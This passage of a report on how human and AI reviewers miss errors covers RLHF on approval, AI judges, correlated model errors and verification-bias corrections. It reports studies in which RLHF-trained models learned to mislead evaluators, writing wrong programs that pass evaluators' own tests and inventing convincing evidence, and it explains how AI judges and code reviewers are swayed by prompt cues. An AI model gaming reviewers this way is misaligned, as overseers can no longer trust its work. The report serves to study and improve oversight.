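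This may be because seeing a verdict leads raters to expect a particular answer before they have weighed the evidence. Jain and colleagues didn't test that explanation directly, and raters may also have relied on the verdict to save effort. In a later round, when the raters had more practice, evidence alone no longer helped, and showing them everything, including the verdict and confidence score, lowered their accuracy.

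### How training on approval changes the errors

Reviewers' mistakes also affect a model when developers train it on the reviewers' verdicts. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's answers or choose the better of two. Developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those judgements, then adjust the first model so that its answers get high predicted ratings.

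Suppose a model is trained on ratings from the reviewer of the 1,000 outputs, and the training cuts the surprising errors from 60 to 20 but leaves the 40 expected ones, which the reviewer approved.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Surprising errors, all caught | 60 | 20 |
| Expected errors, all escaped | 40 | 40 |
| Logged error rate | 6% | 2% |
| True error rate | 10% | 6% |
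| Share of errors that escape | 40% | 67% |

The training improved the AI, and the reviewer has fewer outputs to repair. But the reviewer was already catching every surprising error. People who use the reviewed outputs still receive 40 errors per 1,000, the same as before the training.

Surprise also becomes a weaker sign of error. If the 40 corrected outputs surprise the reviewer as often as other correct ones do, 114 outputs are now surprising and 20 of those are wrong. The error rate among surprising outputs has fallen from 40% to 18%, while the rate among expected outputs has barely changed, from 4.7% to 4.5%. Because checks now find errors less often, the reviewer may conclude that even the surprising outputs need less attention.

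Training might affect the 40 expected errors too. A model that learns to read tables more carefully to avoid surprising errors will probably make fewer errors of both kinds. But training on approval can also turn a surprising error into an expected one without making the answer correct. If this happened to ten of the 40 surprising errors that disappeared, the log would still show an error rate of 2%, but the true rate would be 7%. Reviewers would miss 50 errors, so the reviewed outputs would contain more errors than before the training.

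### Models that became more convincing when wrong

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of that last possibility. They trained small models (about seven billion parameters) to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five evaluators judged the answers about passages, with three minutes per question and access to the text. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with ten minutes per program, and could write and run their own tests.

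| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general user preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved more outputs after the training, but the models' accuracy barely improved. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the difference isn't due to easier questions.

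The evaluators did not check the trained model's answers any less. They used the full three minutes on the passages in both cases, spent slightly longer on its programs (558 seconds against 540), and wrote slightly more tests for them.

The programming result shows most clearly how training can adapt a model's errors to a reviewer's habits. In a pilot study by Wen and colleagues, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model during training whenever its program passed the two simplest tests available. After this training, the model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, whereas the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 27% of the official tests, while the original model's program passed 58%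 of the official tests.

Evaluators also tended to check first for code that would crash on unusual inputs, and the trained model made fewer such mistakes. Its wrong programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their tests. On the passages, the trained model invented more convincing evidence, while the original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other.

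When the researchers instead rewarded models for actual correctness, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward, rather than training in general, was the cause.

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code and argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) that the training was unrealistic. The code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and it also cut off about a third of the programming problems. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right.

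Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three set-ups, which used passages and general user preferences, with a newer model and the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they used the newer model but cut the text as before, accuracy stayed near chance. They did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the programming task. They accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they think the original experiment greatly exaggerates its effect in ordinary RLHF.

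The criticism is convincing for the passages. If a model can't find the right answer and its judge can't recognise it, training can only make the model more persuasive. Wen and colleagues defended leaving out the text as a realistic way to represent a person with too little time to check, and some hurried raters may well be like that. On that reading, the experiment shows what happens when a judge can assess only plausibility, but not how often RLHF leads to this result. People did accept more of the trained models' wrong answers, and the criticism applies to the programming result too, but less strongly.

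### What later studies add

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. After training, evaluators gave more than 80% of responses the top rating, a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and *paltering* (misleading people with literally true statements). A rater who checks only for false sentences would miss paltering.

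*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) covers a related case, in which models were rewarded for how far they changed someone's belief. Rewarding only this substantially increased misaligned behaviour, including fabrication, because honest and dishonest persuasion earned the same reward. Training a model to influence people does not inevitably make it mislead them, however. The models became both better behaved and more persuasive when training combined explicit guidance on strategy, a stronger starting model and a reward that also depended on the methods used.

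Raters can easily see when a reference is missing, but a real source that doesn't support the claim looks normal until they open it. In *Search Arena* (2025), users compared answers from AI systems that search the web. A statistical model of their votes gave almost the same positive weight to irrelevant citations (0.27) as to citations that supported the claim (0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Training a model on these votes would therefore reward it almost as much for adding an irrelevant source as for adding a supporting one.

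Specialists seem to be more careful. On *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform where researchers compare answers about scientific literature, raters clearly preferred citations that were relevant and attached to the right claim. Hou, Daumé and colleagues analysed 12,249 of the platform's votes in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) and found that researchers preferred a wider range of sources but fewer citations overall.

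In a smaller set of 169 comparisons by PhD-level annotators, Hou and colleagues found that answers lost votes when the citations in the text did not match the reference list. The annotators had access to the sources, but they could notice this mismatch without opening any. Training on their votes should reduce these mismatches, but it will reduce unsupported claims only to the extent that the annotators read the cited sources.

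Asking raters to explain their choices may not reveal mistakes. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose the better of two AI responses and then justify the choice. In 200 cases, the justification page secretly showed the response they had rejected. People noticed only 9% of the swaps. One participant chose an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate", although it had the facts wrong. Participants saw only one response when they wrote their reasons, so some may have trusted the page over their memory.

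Standard tests of a reward model can also miss bad labels. When Wu reversed 10% of the labels at random, the reward model's accuracy on pairs of responses fell by only 0.9 percentage points. With half the labels reversed, using the reward model to pick the best of up to 64 responses worked no better than picking at random. Yet the reward model's score for the chosen response kept rising as the number of responses increased.

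The errors reviewers miss aren't random, and Wu's results suggest that it matters which labels are wrong. Reversing the 30% of labels where the two responses were closest in quality nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% where one response was clearly better did limited damage. Wu also describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of ratings, that people found only by inspecting the data manually, months after its release. Correcting the bug changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

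## Relying on AI judges

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often use an AI judge instead. The judge reads a question and an answer and returns a verdict such as "correct" or "incorrect", or it compares two answers and picks the better one. Some developers supply a *reference answer*, which they believe to be right, and ask the judge whether the answer matches it. Without a reference, the judge has to rely on its training or on information it can find.

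An AI judge's expectations come from the knowledge it acquired in training and from its prompt. Researchers can measure that knowledge by asking the model the question before showing it an answer to grade. The prompt may include information about who wrote the output, what an earlier check found, or how often the author makes mistakes. In the returns example, an AI reviewer that reads "for 30 days" the way the coding agent did will expect `< 30`. A note that all the tests passed gives it another reason to expect the code to be right.

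An output that conflicts with an AI judge's expectations could change the judge's verdict, how much it checks, or both. Most experiments on AI judges measure only the verdict.

### Grading against a reference the judge disagrees with

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told thirteen AI judges to grade by the reference. Each question came with two candidate answers, one matching the original reference and the other matching the wrong replacement. The judge only had to approve the candidate that matched the reference in its prompt and reject the other, which required no knowledge of the subject.

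The researchers chose some wrong references at random from other questions with the same type of answer, such as a person's name. GPT-5 wrote the others, which were plausible mistakes. For a question about goalkeepers whose answer was Gianluigi Buffon, the random reference was Joyce John II, who is not a footballer, and the plausible one was Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper.

The table gives results for five of the judges on SciQ, a set of science questions.

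| Judge | Accuracy with the original reference | Accuracy after a random swap | Drop after a plausible swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 13.2 points |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 22.0 points |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 19.1 points |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 3.5 points |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 1.3 points |

GPT-4o's score of 49.8% suggests that it rejected most candidates, both those that gave the true answer and those that matched the swapped reference, since a judge that rejected every candidate would score 50% on this test. A judge that ignored the reference and used only its own knowledge would score close to zero, because it would approve the true answer and reject the one that matched the reference. Lee and colleagues found that judges did worst on candidates that matched the swapped reference, often rejecting them, which was wrong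 under the developers' instructions.

The judges had more trouble with facts they were likely to know well. Accuracy fell further when the swapped reference was a famous person than when it was an obscure one, and further on facts that never change than on facts that change quickly. When the researchers used a judge's own wrong answer as the swapped reference, the gap in accuracy between the original and swapped references nearly disappeared.

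Lee and colleagues conclude that judges fail when a reference contradicts their learned knowledge. But in that last test, the judge apparently graded about as well with the original reference, which contradicted its own answer, as with the reference that matched its answer. Conflict alone probably isn't enough to cause the failure, then. Models may be less confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, and so follow a reference that corrects them.

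Changing the instructions helped only partly. A firmer instruction to follow the reference cut GPT-4o's drop after random swaps on SciQ from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2 points, though it reduced the drop after plausible swaps. Written reasoning seems to have made the model rely more on its own knowledge when the reference was absurd.

Models trained to reason did much better than this suggests. Lee and colleagues say the problem persists in more capable judges. That is true of larger models within a family, but GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points. GPT-5 is also more than a year old, so current judges may rarely fail this particular test.

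A judge can also be right to overrule a reference answer. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) reviewed 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the maths and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, a widely used test of chatbots. Fifteen had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. A judge would help its developers by flagging such a reference. If it silently overruled the reference instead, they couldn't interpret its verdict, because they would assume that it had used the reference.

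### Why some models follow the prompt too much

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) seem to have found the opposite problem. In a later version of the paper, GPT-5.2 gave the expected answer 89.2% of the time when an accompanying passage agreed with its prior belief, but only 33.7% of the time when a plausible passage contradicted that belief.

The difference is mainly in the task. Judges in the swapped-reference experiment were supposed to follow the prompt but relied too much on memory, while GPT-5.2 was supposed to answer from memory but used a distracting passage. In both cases, the models used information they had been instructed not to use.

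Sun and colleagues also gave models the reverse task of answering only from the passage. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when the passage was implausible than when it agreed with the model's belief. The same model can therefore rely too much on the prompt in one task and too much on memory in another.

Plausibility had a similar effect in both studies. One of Sun's questions was about how the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, formed. If a model's own answer was a boulder, a passage crediting Mars's gravity was a plausible contradiction, and one crediting a dance party was implausible. When GPT-5.2 had to answer from memory, the implausible passages misled it much less than the plausible ones, and its score was 71.8%. Lee's judges also departed more from absurd references than from plausible ones. A plausible mistake in the prompt is therefore more likely to change what a model accepts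 than an absurd one, which the model is more likely to override with its own knowledge.

GPT-5.2 didn't follow the instruction to ignore the passage, but the answer it adopted may have been defensible. Sun and colleagues built the test from questions with at least two acceptable answers, and the plausible passages came from realistic sources. The drop to 33.7% therefore doesn't mean that the model adopted false answers in most of these cases.

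Older studies disagreed for similar reasons. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that models in a 2021 experiment kept their remembered answer 47% of the time when researchers had only swapped a name in the passage. In a 2024 experiment with well-written contradictions, models followed the passage 96% of the time. Models given 50 to 100 passages almost never used their remembered answers. How an AI judge handles a conflict therefore depends on the quality and amount of evidence in its prompt, as well as on the task.

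Sun and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's grading with that of people on 50 answers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Kappa was 0.79 between GPT-4o and the people, and 0.90 among the people themselves. One disagreement involved the question of whether a toothache can be treated at home, for which the reference answer was "Yes". The answer under review repeated a deliberately absurd passage that recommended sandpaper and motor oil, and GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. The developers had asked only whether the answer matched the reference, though most people would want a judge to object to that advice.

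*DERELAB* (2026) tested how models revise a conclusion when they receive new information, and reports statistically significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. Several models correctly identified new information as weakening a conclusion, yet still endorsed the conclusion in the same reply. That isn't always a mistake, since a weakened conclusion can remain more likely than not. But even when an AI judge mentions contrary evidence, that evidence may not have affected its verdict.

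### Details in the prompt that change the verdict

AI code reviewers are often given more than the code. Their prompts may include the author's name, a description of the change and the results of earlier scans. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) kept the code the same and varied this kind of information. They asked eight models whether pieces of code contained a security flaw. The main dataset had 435 vulnerable pieces of C and C++ code, each paired with a harmless counterpart.

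The table shows how much the share of vulnerable C and C++ code that each commercial model flagged rose or fell, in percentage points.

| Change to the prompt | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stresses the harm of missing a flaw, instead of the benefit of clearing safe code | +21 | +14 | +20 |
| Says an earlier scan marked the code vulnerable, instead of safe | −9 | +28 | +4 |
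| Names a junior developer as the author, instead of a leading security engineer | −4 | −1 | +4 |

Across all eight models, average susceptibility was 33.2% for the wording of the task, 23.5% for an earlier verdict and 18.4% for the author's reputation. These cues sometimes had the opposite of the expected effect. GPT-5.2 flagged fewer flaws after an earlier scan had called the code vulnerable, and caught more than usual when the author was a security expert.

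Averages can also hide large effects. On average, reputation appears to have almost no effect on Claude, but changing the author changed its verdict on 27 vulnerable pieces of code. It flagged 12 only when the author was the junior developer and 15 only when the author was the expert.

None of this made the models much better at finding flaws. When a prompt led a model to flag more of the vulnerable code, it also led the model to flag more of the harmless code, by about the same amount. In the tests of author reputation, between 49% and 55% of the code that models flagged was vulnerable. Half of the code in the dataset was vulnerable, so flagging pieces at random would have done about as well.

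This limits how far the result applies. A model that can hardly tell vulnerable code from harmless code has little besides the prompt to base its judgement on, while a model that clearly recognises the flaw might ignore the author's job title. The results by type of flaw fit this explanation. Reputation shifted detection by an average of 17 points for flaws that require reasoning about what a program does, but by only 9 points for flaws with a recognisable pattern. Errors that can be found only through reasoning are also the most likely to look normal.

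Shahriar and colleagues limited each explanation to ten words and recorded only the answer, so their experiment can't distinguish whether a reassuring author made the models examine the code less or only made them less willing to call it vulnerable.

### How hard an AI judge checks

Some AI judges can do more than read the work. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses its title as the name for a judge that carries out explicit checks, such as opening a document, inspecting a file or asking another model to examine one part of the work. The judge uses each result to guide its next check or its verdict. A log of these actions measures checking effort more directly than researchers usually can for people.

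Lijo used such a log to test whether an AI reviewer checks less when it has been led to expect good work. The reviewer, a Claude model, received short briefs containing nine financial figures, three for each of three companies. It could look up the true figures in the companies' filings, one line at a time. Lijo told it in the prompt that each lookup would take three minutes and each missed error would waste ten hours.

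Twelve of the 40 briefs contained a seeded error. The reviewer saw the same briefs under three different descriptions of how often their author made mistakes.

| What the prompt said about the error rate | Average lookups per brief | Errors that escaped, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, which was true | About 9 | 0 |
| 3% | 1.85 | 9 |
| 3%, with a warning to treat the figure as unverified | 2.05 | 7 |

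When told the 3% figure, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of its 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The warning made little difference. In 26 of the 40 reviews with the warning, the reviewer wrote that the 3% figure was unverified and then checked nothing. Lijo cites a similar result for AI judges that see earlier scores, which still influenced them after they were told to disregard them. Removing misleading information from the prompt has worked better than warning about it.

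The reviewer's checking was sensible given what it had been told. Nine lookups take 27 minutes. At an error rate of 3%, accepting a brief unread has an expected loss of 18 minutes (3% of ten hours), so checking everything isn't worth the time. At 30%, the expected loss is 180 minutes. The reviewer's mistake was to rely on an error rate it couldn't confirm without checking some briefs.

It also tended to check everything or nothing. In a separate set of 120 reviews in which the stated error rate was true, it looked up either none of the lines or all nine in 96% of reviews. At a 2% error rate, it looked up none in three quarters of the reviews, and at 10% and above it checked every line in every review. The checking-time formula instead predicts that checking increases gradually with the error rate.

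Lijo varied the author's reputation, not whether a particular output was surprising, and the AI reviewer often decided how much to check before any figure could contradict its expectations. The experiment therefore shows that an AI reviewer's effort can depend on how reliable it expects the author to be, but not that it checks surprising figures more than expected ones.

One of Lijo's smaller results suggests that an AI reviewer may use its lookups on figures that look wrong. When allowed only one lookup on a brief with an error, the reviewer chose the line that exposed the error 32% of the time, about twice as often as a random choice would have. It was also best at catching errors in which one company's figure appeared under another company's name. That mistake leaves the same number in the brief twice, so it looks odd even without the filings. The evidence is thin, because the 32% comes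 from only 25 briefs.

A direct test would repeat the human experiments with an AI judge, measuring effort by the judge's tool calls or the length of its reasoning. No published study appears to have done this.

The closest study, *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), tested AI judges that can investigate before they decide. It added a sentence to the prompt stating a verdict that someone had supposedly already reached. The sentence led every judge to abandon a substantial number of correct verdicts on all five datasets. The judges still investigated, but they used the investigation to justify the stated verdict. Counting tool calls would have made them look careful, just as counting sources would have for the psychiatrists who searched mainly for support for their first diagnosis.

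The commercial judges in that experiment switched to the stated verdict more often when they investigated more. The extra investigation may not have been the cause, since hard cases might lead to both more investigation and more changed verdicts. In Lijo's experiment, by contrast, the reviewer corrected the error all 20 times that it looked up a line exposing the mistake. Those lookups returned the exact figure, which left little to interpret. More checking probably helps most when a check gives a definite answer.

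Studies of reasoning length provide weaker evidence. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers measure the length of these steps in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), an open model from OpenAI wrote an average of 41 tokens before answering trivia questions when it recalled the answer and 174 when it did not. A judge that behaved the same way would reason least about outputs on familiar questions. But this model was answering questions, not judging answers that agreed or disagreed with its own.

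*Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) found that Gemini 3 reasoned longer about questions where people's judgments varied more (correlation 0.50). This links effort to uncertainty, which can be high even when nothing is surprising.

Longer reasoning also doesn't necessarily improve checking. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) found that verification and revision made up most of what four reasoning models did, but over 90% of the revisions didn't change whether the answer was correct. A judge could write several more paragraphs of reasoning about a surprising output and be no more likely to reach the right verdict.

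### Judges that cannot answer the question

An AI judge without a reference may not know the correct answer, and more effort may not solve that problem. To measure how much this matters, Krumdick and colleagues compared the grades of AI judges with those of human experts. The experts graded 1,200 answers from six AI models. Some of the answers were to MT-Bench questions, and the rest were to a set of 160 difficult questions about business and finance that financial professionals had written, along with full answers.

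Without a correct reference, the judges agreed closely with the experts only on questions the judges could answer themselves. In one test, GPT-4o had to pick the correct answer from a pair. On questions it could not answer, its agreement with the experts fell from a kappa of 0.86 to 0.16, only a little better than chance, when it used its own answer as the reference.

Giving the judge an expert's reference answer largely fixed this. Even Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model than GPT-4o, could grade better with an expert's reference than GPT-4o could without one. But a bad reference was worse than none. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, agreement with the experts was 0.69 with an expert's reference, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one.

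This last result seems to conflict with Lee's finding that judges ignore wrong references. The wrong references in Krumdick and colleagues' test were plausible because they kept the style of the expert's answer and changed only part of the reasoning and the result. The questions were also hard enough that many judges probably had no firm answer of their own. Judges seem to follow wrong references in those conditions and override them when the subject is familiar and the reference is absurd. A developer therefore can't count on a judge to notice a subtle mistake in the reference.

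An AI judge's overall agreement score can hide how unreliable it is on questions it can't answer itself. If the judge can answer most of the questions in a test set, it will agree with experts on most verdicts and score well. Developers who then use it to grade harder questions would be relying on verdicts that are close to guesses.

### Errors that AI models share

An AI judge that gets a question wrong may still reject another model's wrong answer if the two made different mistakes, but it approves the answer if they made the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake, using public records of how hundreds of them answered multiple-choice questions.

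| | Stanford's HELM leaderboard | Hugging Face leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Two wrong models chose the same wrong answer | 60% | 42% |
| Expected if they chose among wrong answers at random | 33% | 13% |

Suppose a judge also fails half of the questions that the author failed. At the HELM rate, it would make the same mistake as the author on 30% of all the questions the author failed, and approve those wrong answers. If models chose among wrong answers at random, it would approve about 17%.

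Comparing models' shared wrong answers with random choice exaggerates how unusual the agreement is. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and people taking the same test would also cluster on them. When several accurate models give the same "wrong" answer, the answer key may also be at fault. But whatever the reason for the agreement, a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is checking will miss it.

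Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models. On HELM, accuracy was the stronger factor. Being from the same company raised the agreement between two wrong models by about 2 percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy raised it by about 5. On the Hugging Face data, the company mattered more. Choosing a judge from another company therefore helps, but two very accurate models may still make many of the same mistakes.

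Kim and colleagues then had models grade one another, using the judge's own answers as the answer key. Judges gave weaker models too much credit because the two shared errors, especially when both came from the same company. They gave stronger models too little credit because a judge that gets a question wrong marks the correct answer as wrong. If developers keep the same judge while the model they are testing improves, the judge will count some of the improvement as errors.

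In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine AI judges grade 39 models' written answers to difficult questions, without reference answers. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, the same pattern as when judges compared multiple-choice selections. The correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84.

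Part of that correlation arises because better models deserve higher scores and also resemble good judges more. After the researchers adjusted for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the nine judges and was still statistically significant for each. In one case, a large Qwen model ranked a small Qwen model above a more accurate large Llama model, scoring them as 71% and 67% correct. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model was right only 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

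Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes have become more alike as they have become more capable. Both studies used older models, so their exact figures may not apply to current judges. Newer judges should make fewer errors in total, but the trend gives no reason to expect their errors to overlap less with those of the models they grade.

### Two equally accurate judges

Counting a judge's correct verdicts doesn't show how many errors it shares with the AI system whose answers it checks. Suppose one system, the author, answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right. Two judges answer the same questions, and each approves the author's answer if it matches its own. Each judge gets 800 questions right, so each gives 800 correct verdicts. Judge A's mistakes are unrelated to the author's, so it makes 20 of the author's 100 mistakes. Judge B is more like the author and makes 60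 of them.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 80 | 40 |
| Wrong answers approved | 20 | 60 |
| Correct answers approved | 720 | 760 |
| Correct answers rejected | 180 | 140 |
| Correct verdicts | 800 | 800 |
| Share of approved answers that are wrong | 2.7% | 7.3% |

Each judge is right 800 times, but Judge B misses three times as many errors. A developer who looked only at how often each judge agreed with an expert would rate them equally good.

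The measure that Goel and colleagues developed separates the two judges by comparing how often the judge and the author are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance. For yes-or-no questions where each model gives a single answer, it is

k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

If a judge is right on 80% of questions, an author is right on 90%, and their errors are independent, both will be right on 72% of questions and both wrong on 2%, for an expected agreement of 74%. Judge A agrees with the author on 74% of questions, which gives a k of zero, while Judge B agrees on 82%, which gives a k of 0.31. Calculating k this way requires questions with known answers, which both models must answer separately.

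Suppose a person fully checks every answer that the judge rejects. Judge A rejects 260 answers, 80 of them wrong, while Judge B rejects 180, 40 of them wrong. Judge B would probably be more popular because it creates less work and approves more of the system's output. But with Judge A, the person checks 80 more answers and finds 40 more errors, a rate of 50%, compared with about 22% among the answers Judge B rejects. A team that has only Judge B never sees those 40 errors, and may take the shorter list of rejections as a sign that the system is doing well.

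## Estimating the errors nobody looked for

The reviewer in the running example checked 150 of 1,000 outputs, found 60 errors and accepted the other 850 unread. Someone with only that log could report an error rate of 40% (60 of the 150 checked) or 6% (60 of all 1,000). The first figure is much too high because the reviewer picked outputs that looked wrong. The second counts every unread output as correct.

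The log shows only that between 6% and 91% of the batch is wrong. The lower figure assumes that all 850 unread outputs are correct, and the upper assumes that they are all wrong. The upper figure is implausible, but the reasons for doubting it, such as experience with similar work, come from outside the log. Reviewing another 1,000 outputs in the same way would not narrow the range.

### Verification bias in medicine

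Medical researchers have the same problem when they measure how well a screening test detects a disease. They need to compare its results with those of a more reliable examination, the *reference standard*. That examination is often invasive or expensive, so doctors mostly use it on patients with abnormal screening results and learn little about the rest. The resulting distortion is called *verification bias*. In AI review, the reviewer's surprise acts as the screening test and a full check as the reference standard.

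Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Most people with an abnormal scan then have a biopsy, but only a tenth of those with a normal scan do.

| Scan | People | Biopsies | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
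| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among people who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But only 40 of the 400 people with normal scans had a biopsy. If the other 360 have cancer at the same rate as those 40, there are about 50 cancers among the 400, and the scan detected only 67 of 117 cancers overall, or 57%.

Begg and Greenes published this correction in 1983. For a batch of AI outputs, it takes the error rate among the checked members of each group and multiplies it by the size of the group:

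estimated errors = sum over groups of (outputs in group × errors found ÷ outputs checked)

Verification bias is easy to overlook. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, Greenes and Begg reviewed 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 and found that 26% had this bias and that their authors had not recognised it.

### Auditing the accepted outputs

To use the correction, the reviewer needs some checks of expected outputs. Suppose a *random audit*, a full check of randomly chosen outputs, covers 200 of the 850 and finds nine errors.

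| | Outputs | Checked | Errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising | 150 | 150 | 60 | 60 |
| Expected | 850 | 200 | 9 | 38 |
| Total | 1,000 | 350 | 69 | 98 |

The 200 expected outputs checked contained nine errors, or 4.5%, which suggests about 38 errors among all 850 expected outputs. Adding the 60 errors found among the surprising outputs gives an estimated error rate of 9.8% for the batch of 1,000, close to the true 10%. Dividing the 69 errors found by the 350 outputs checked would give 19.7%, because the checks cover every surprising output but fewer than a quarter of the expected ones. The same mistake makes the reviewer appear to have caught 87% of the errors (60 of 69), when the corrected estimate is 61% (60 of 98).

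A different random 200 might have contained six errors or 13. An exact 95% interval puts the number of errors among the 850 between 20 and 67. If there were fewer than 20, an audit would find nine or more less than 2.5% of the time, and if there were more than 67, it would find nine or fewer less than 2.5% of the time. Adding the 60 errors already logged gives 80 to 127 errors in the batch, or 8.0% to 12.7%. This range is wide, but it excludes the 6% in the log.

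The estimate is this precise because the reviewer drew the 200 outputs at random. If the reviewer had chosen them in some unknown way, the team would know only that 69 outputs were wrong, 281 were right and 650 were unread. The true error rate could be anywhere from 6.9% to 71.9%.

Small audits give unstable estimates. If the audit covered only 40 expected outputs, finding one error would imply 21 escaped errors in total, two would imply about 43 and three about 64. Cronin and Vickers found the same problem in their cancer example, where finding one missed cancer instead of two raises the scan's corrected detection rate from 77% to 87%. They also describe a real study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer. Of 435 participants, 122 had the reference examination, which found no cases that the test had missed, so the corrected detection rate was 100%. One missed case would have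 lowered it to 70%.

Cronin and Vickers simulated screening studies of 5,000 patients, about 10% of whom had the reference examination. The corrected estimates were about right on average but varied widely, and the studies were roughly as precise as one that fully examined only 100 patients. The number of missed cases found mattered more than the total number of examinations. So checking hundreds of surprising AI outputs adds almost nothing to a reviewer's estimate of the errors among the expected ones.

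### When the checks are not random

The correction assumes that the checked outputs in each group are typical of the unchecked ones. This requires that a reviewer's decision to check an output depend on nothing related to errors except its recorded surprise. A random audit meets this requirement by design, but the checks a reviewer happened to make usually don't.

Suppose that 500 of the 850 expected outputs are short and contain five errors, while the other 350 are long and contain 35. A reviewer with some spare time checks 200 short outputs and 20 long ones, and finds two errors in each group. With four errors in 220 checks, the correction gives an estimate of about 15 escaped errors when there are 40. If the log records length, the team can apply the correction to short and long outputs separately and get 5 + 35 = 40. Without that record, the team can't detect the problem.

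The estimate can also be too high. A reviewer may label an output "expected" but check it anyway because something about it seems slightly odd. If 200 checks chosen this way contain 20 errors, the corrected estimate is 85 escaped errors, more than twice the true number.

*Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) points out that researchers can't test this assumption with the data they have, because the information that would expose a failure is missing. It recommends recording anything that might influence who gets the reference examination. Researchers can then use *multiple imputation*, which fills in each missing result several times based on similar patients, so that the spread of the answers reflects the uncertainty. If they suspect that an unrecorded factor influenced who got the examination, they can calculate how much the estimate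 would change under different assumptions about that factor.

These methods are useful in medicine because doctors can't always examine a random sample of apparently healthy people. Such a sample would solve the statistical problem, but as Cronin and Vickers note, it would subject people with no sign of disease to unnecessary procedures. Auditing an AI output takes time but usually harms nobody, so a team that still has the outputs has less reason to rely on a statistical correction.

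Choosing outputs at random for an audit is not enough if the audit uses a weaker check than the surprising outputs get. De Groot and colleagues describe a study of a simple test for elbow fractures, in which patients who failed the test had an X-ray and most of those who passed got a follow-up phone call. The study treated the X-ray and the phone call as equivalent. But 181 patients who passed had an X-ray anyway, and correcting the results with their data showed that the share of passing patients without a fracture was lower than the study had reported and below its 97% target.

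Review teams make the same mistake when they run the code for surprising outputs but only reread the expected ones. Rereading is especially weak against shared errors. If the auditor recognises only half of the errors in expected outputs, an audit of 200 would find four or five, and the correction would estimate about 19 escaped errors. The statistical interval would not account for the errors the auditor missed, because it is calculated as if every check were correct.

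### Rechecking only the disagreements

Another shortcut is to compare two sets of answers and look closely only where they differ. Medical researchers call this *discrepant analysis* or *discrepant resolution*. They give the same people a new test and an established but imperfect one, then use a third test, the *resolver*, to settle the disagreements. Where the first two tests agree, the researchers assume both are right.

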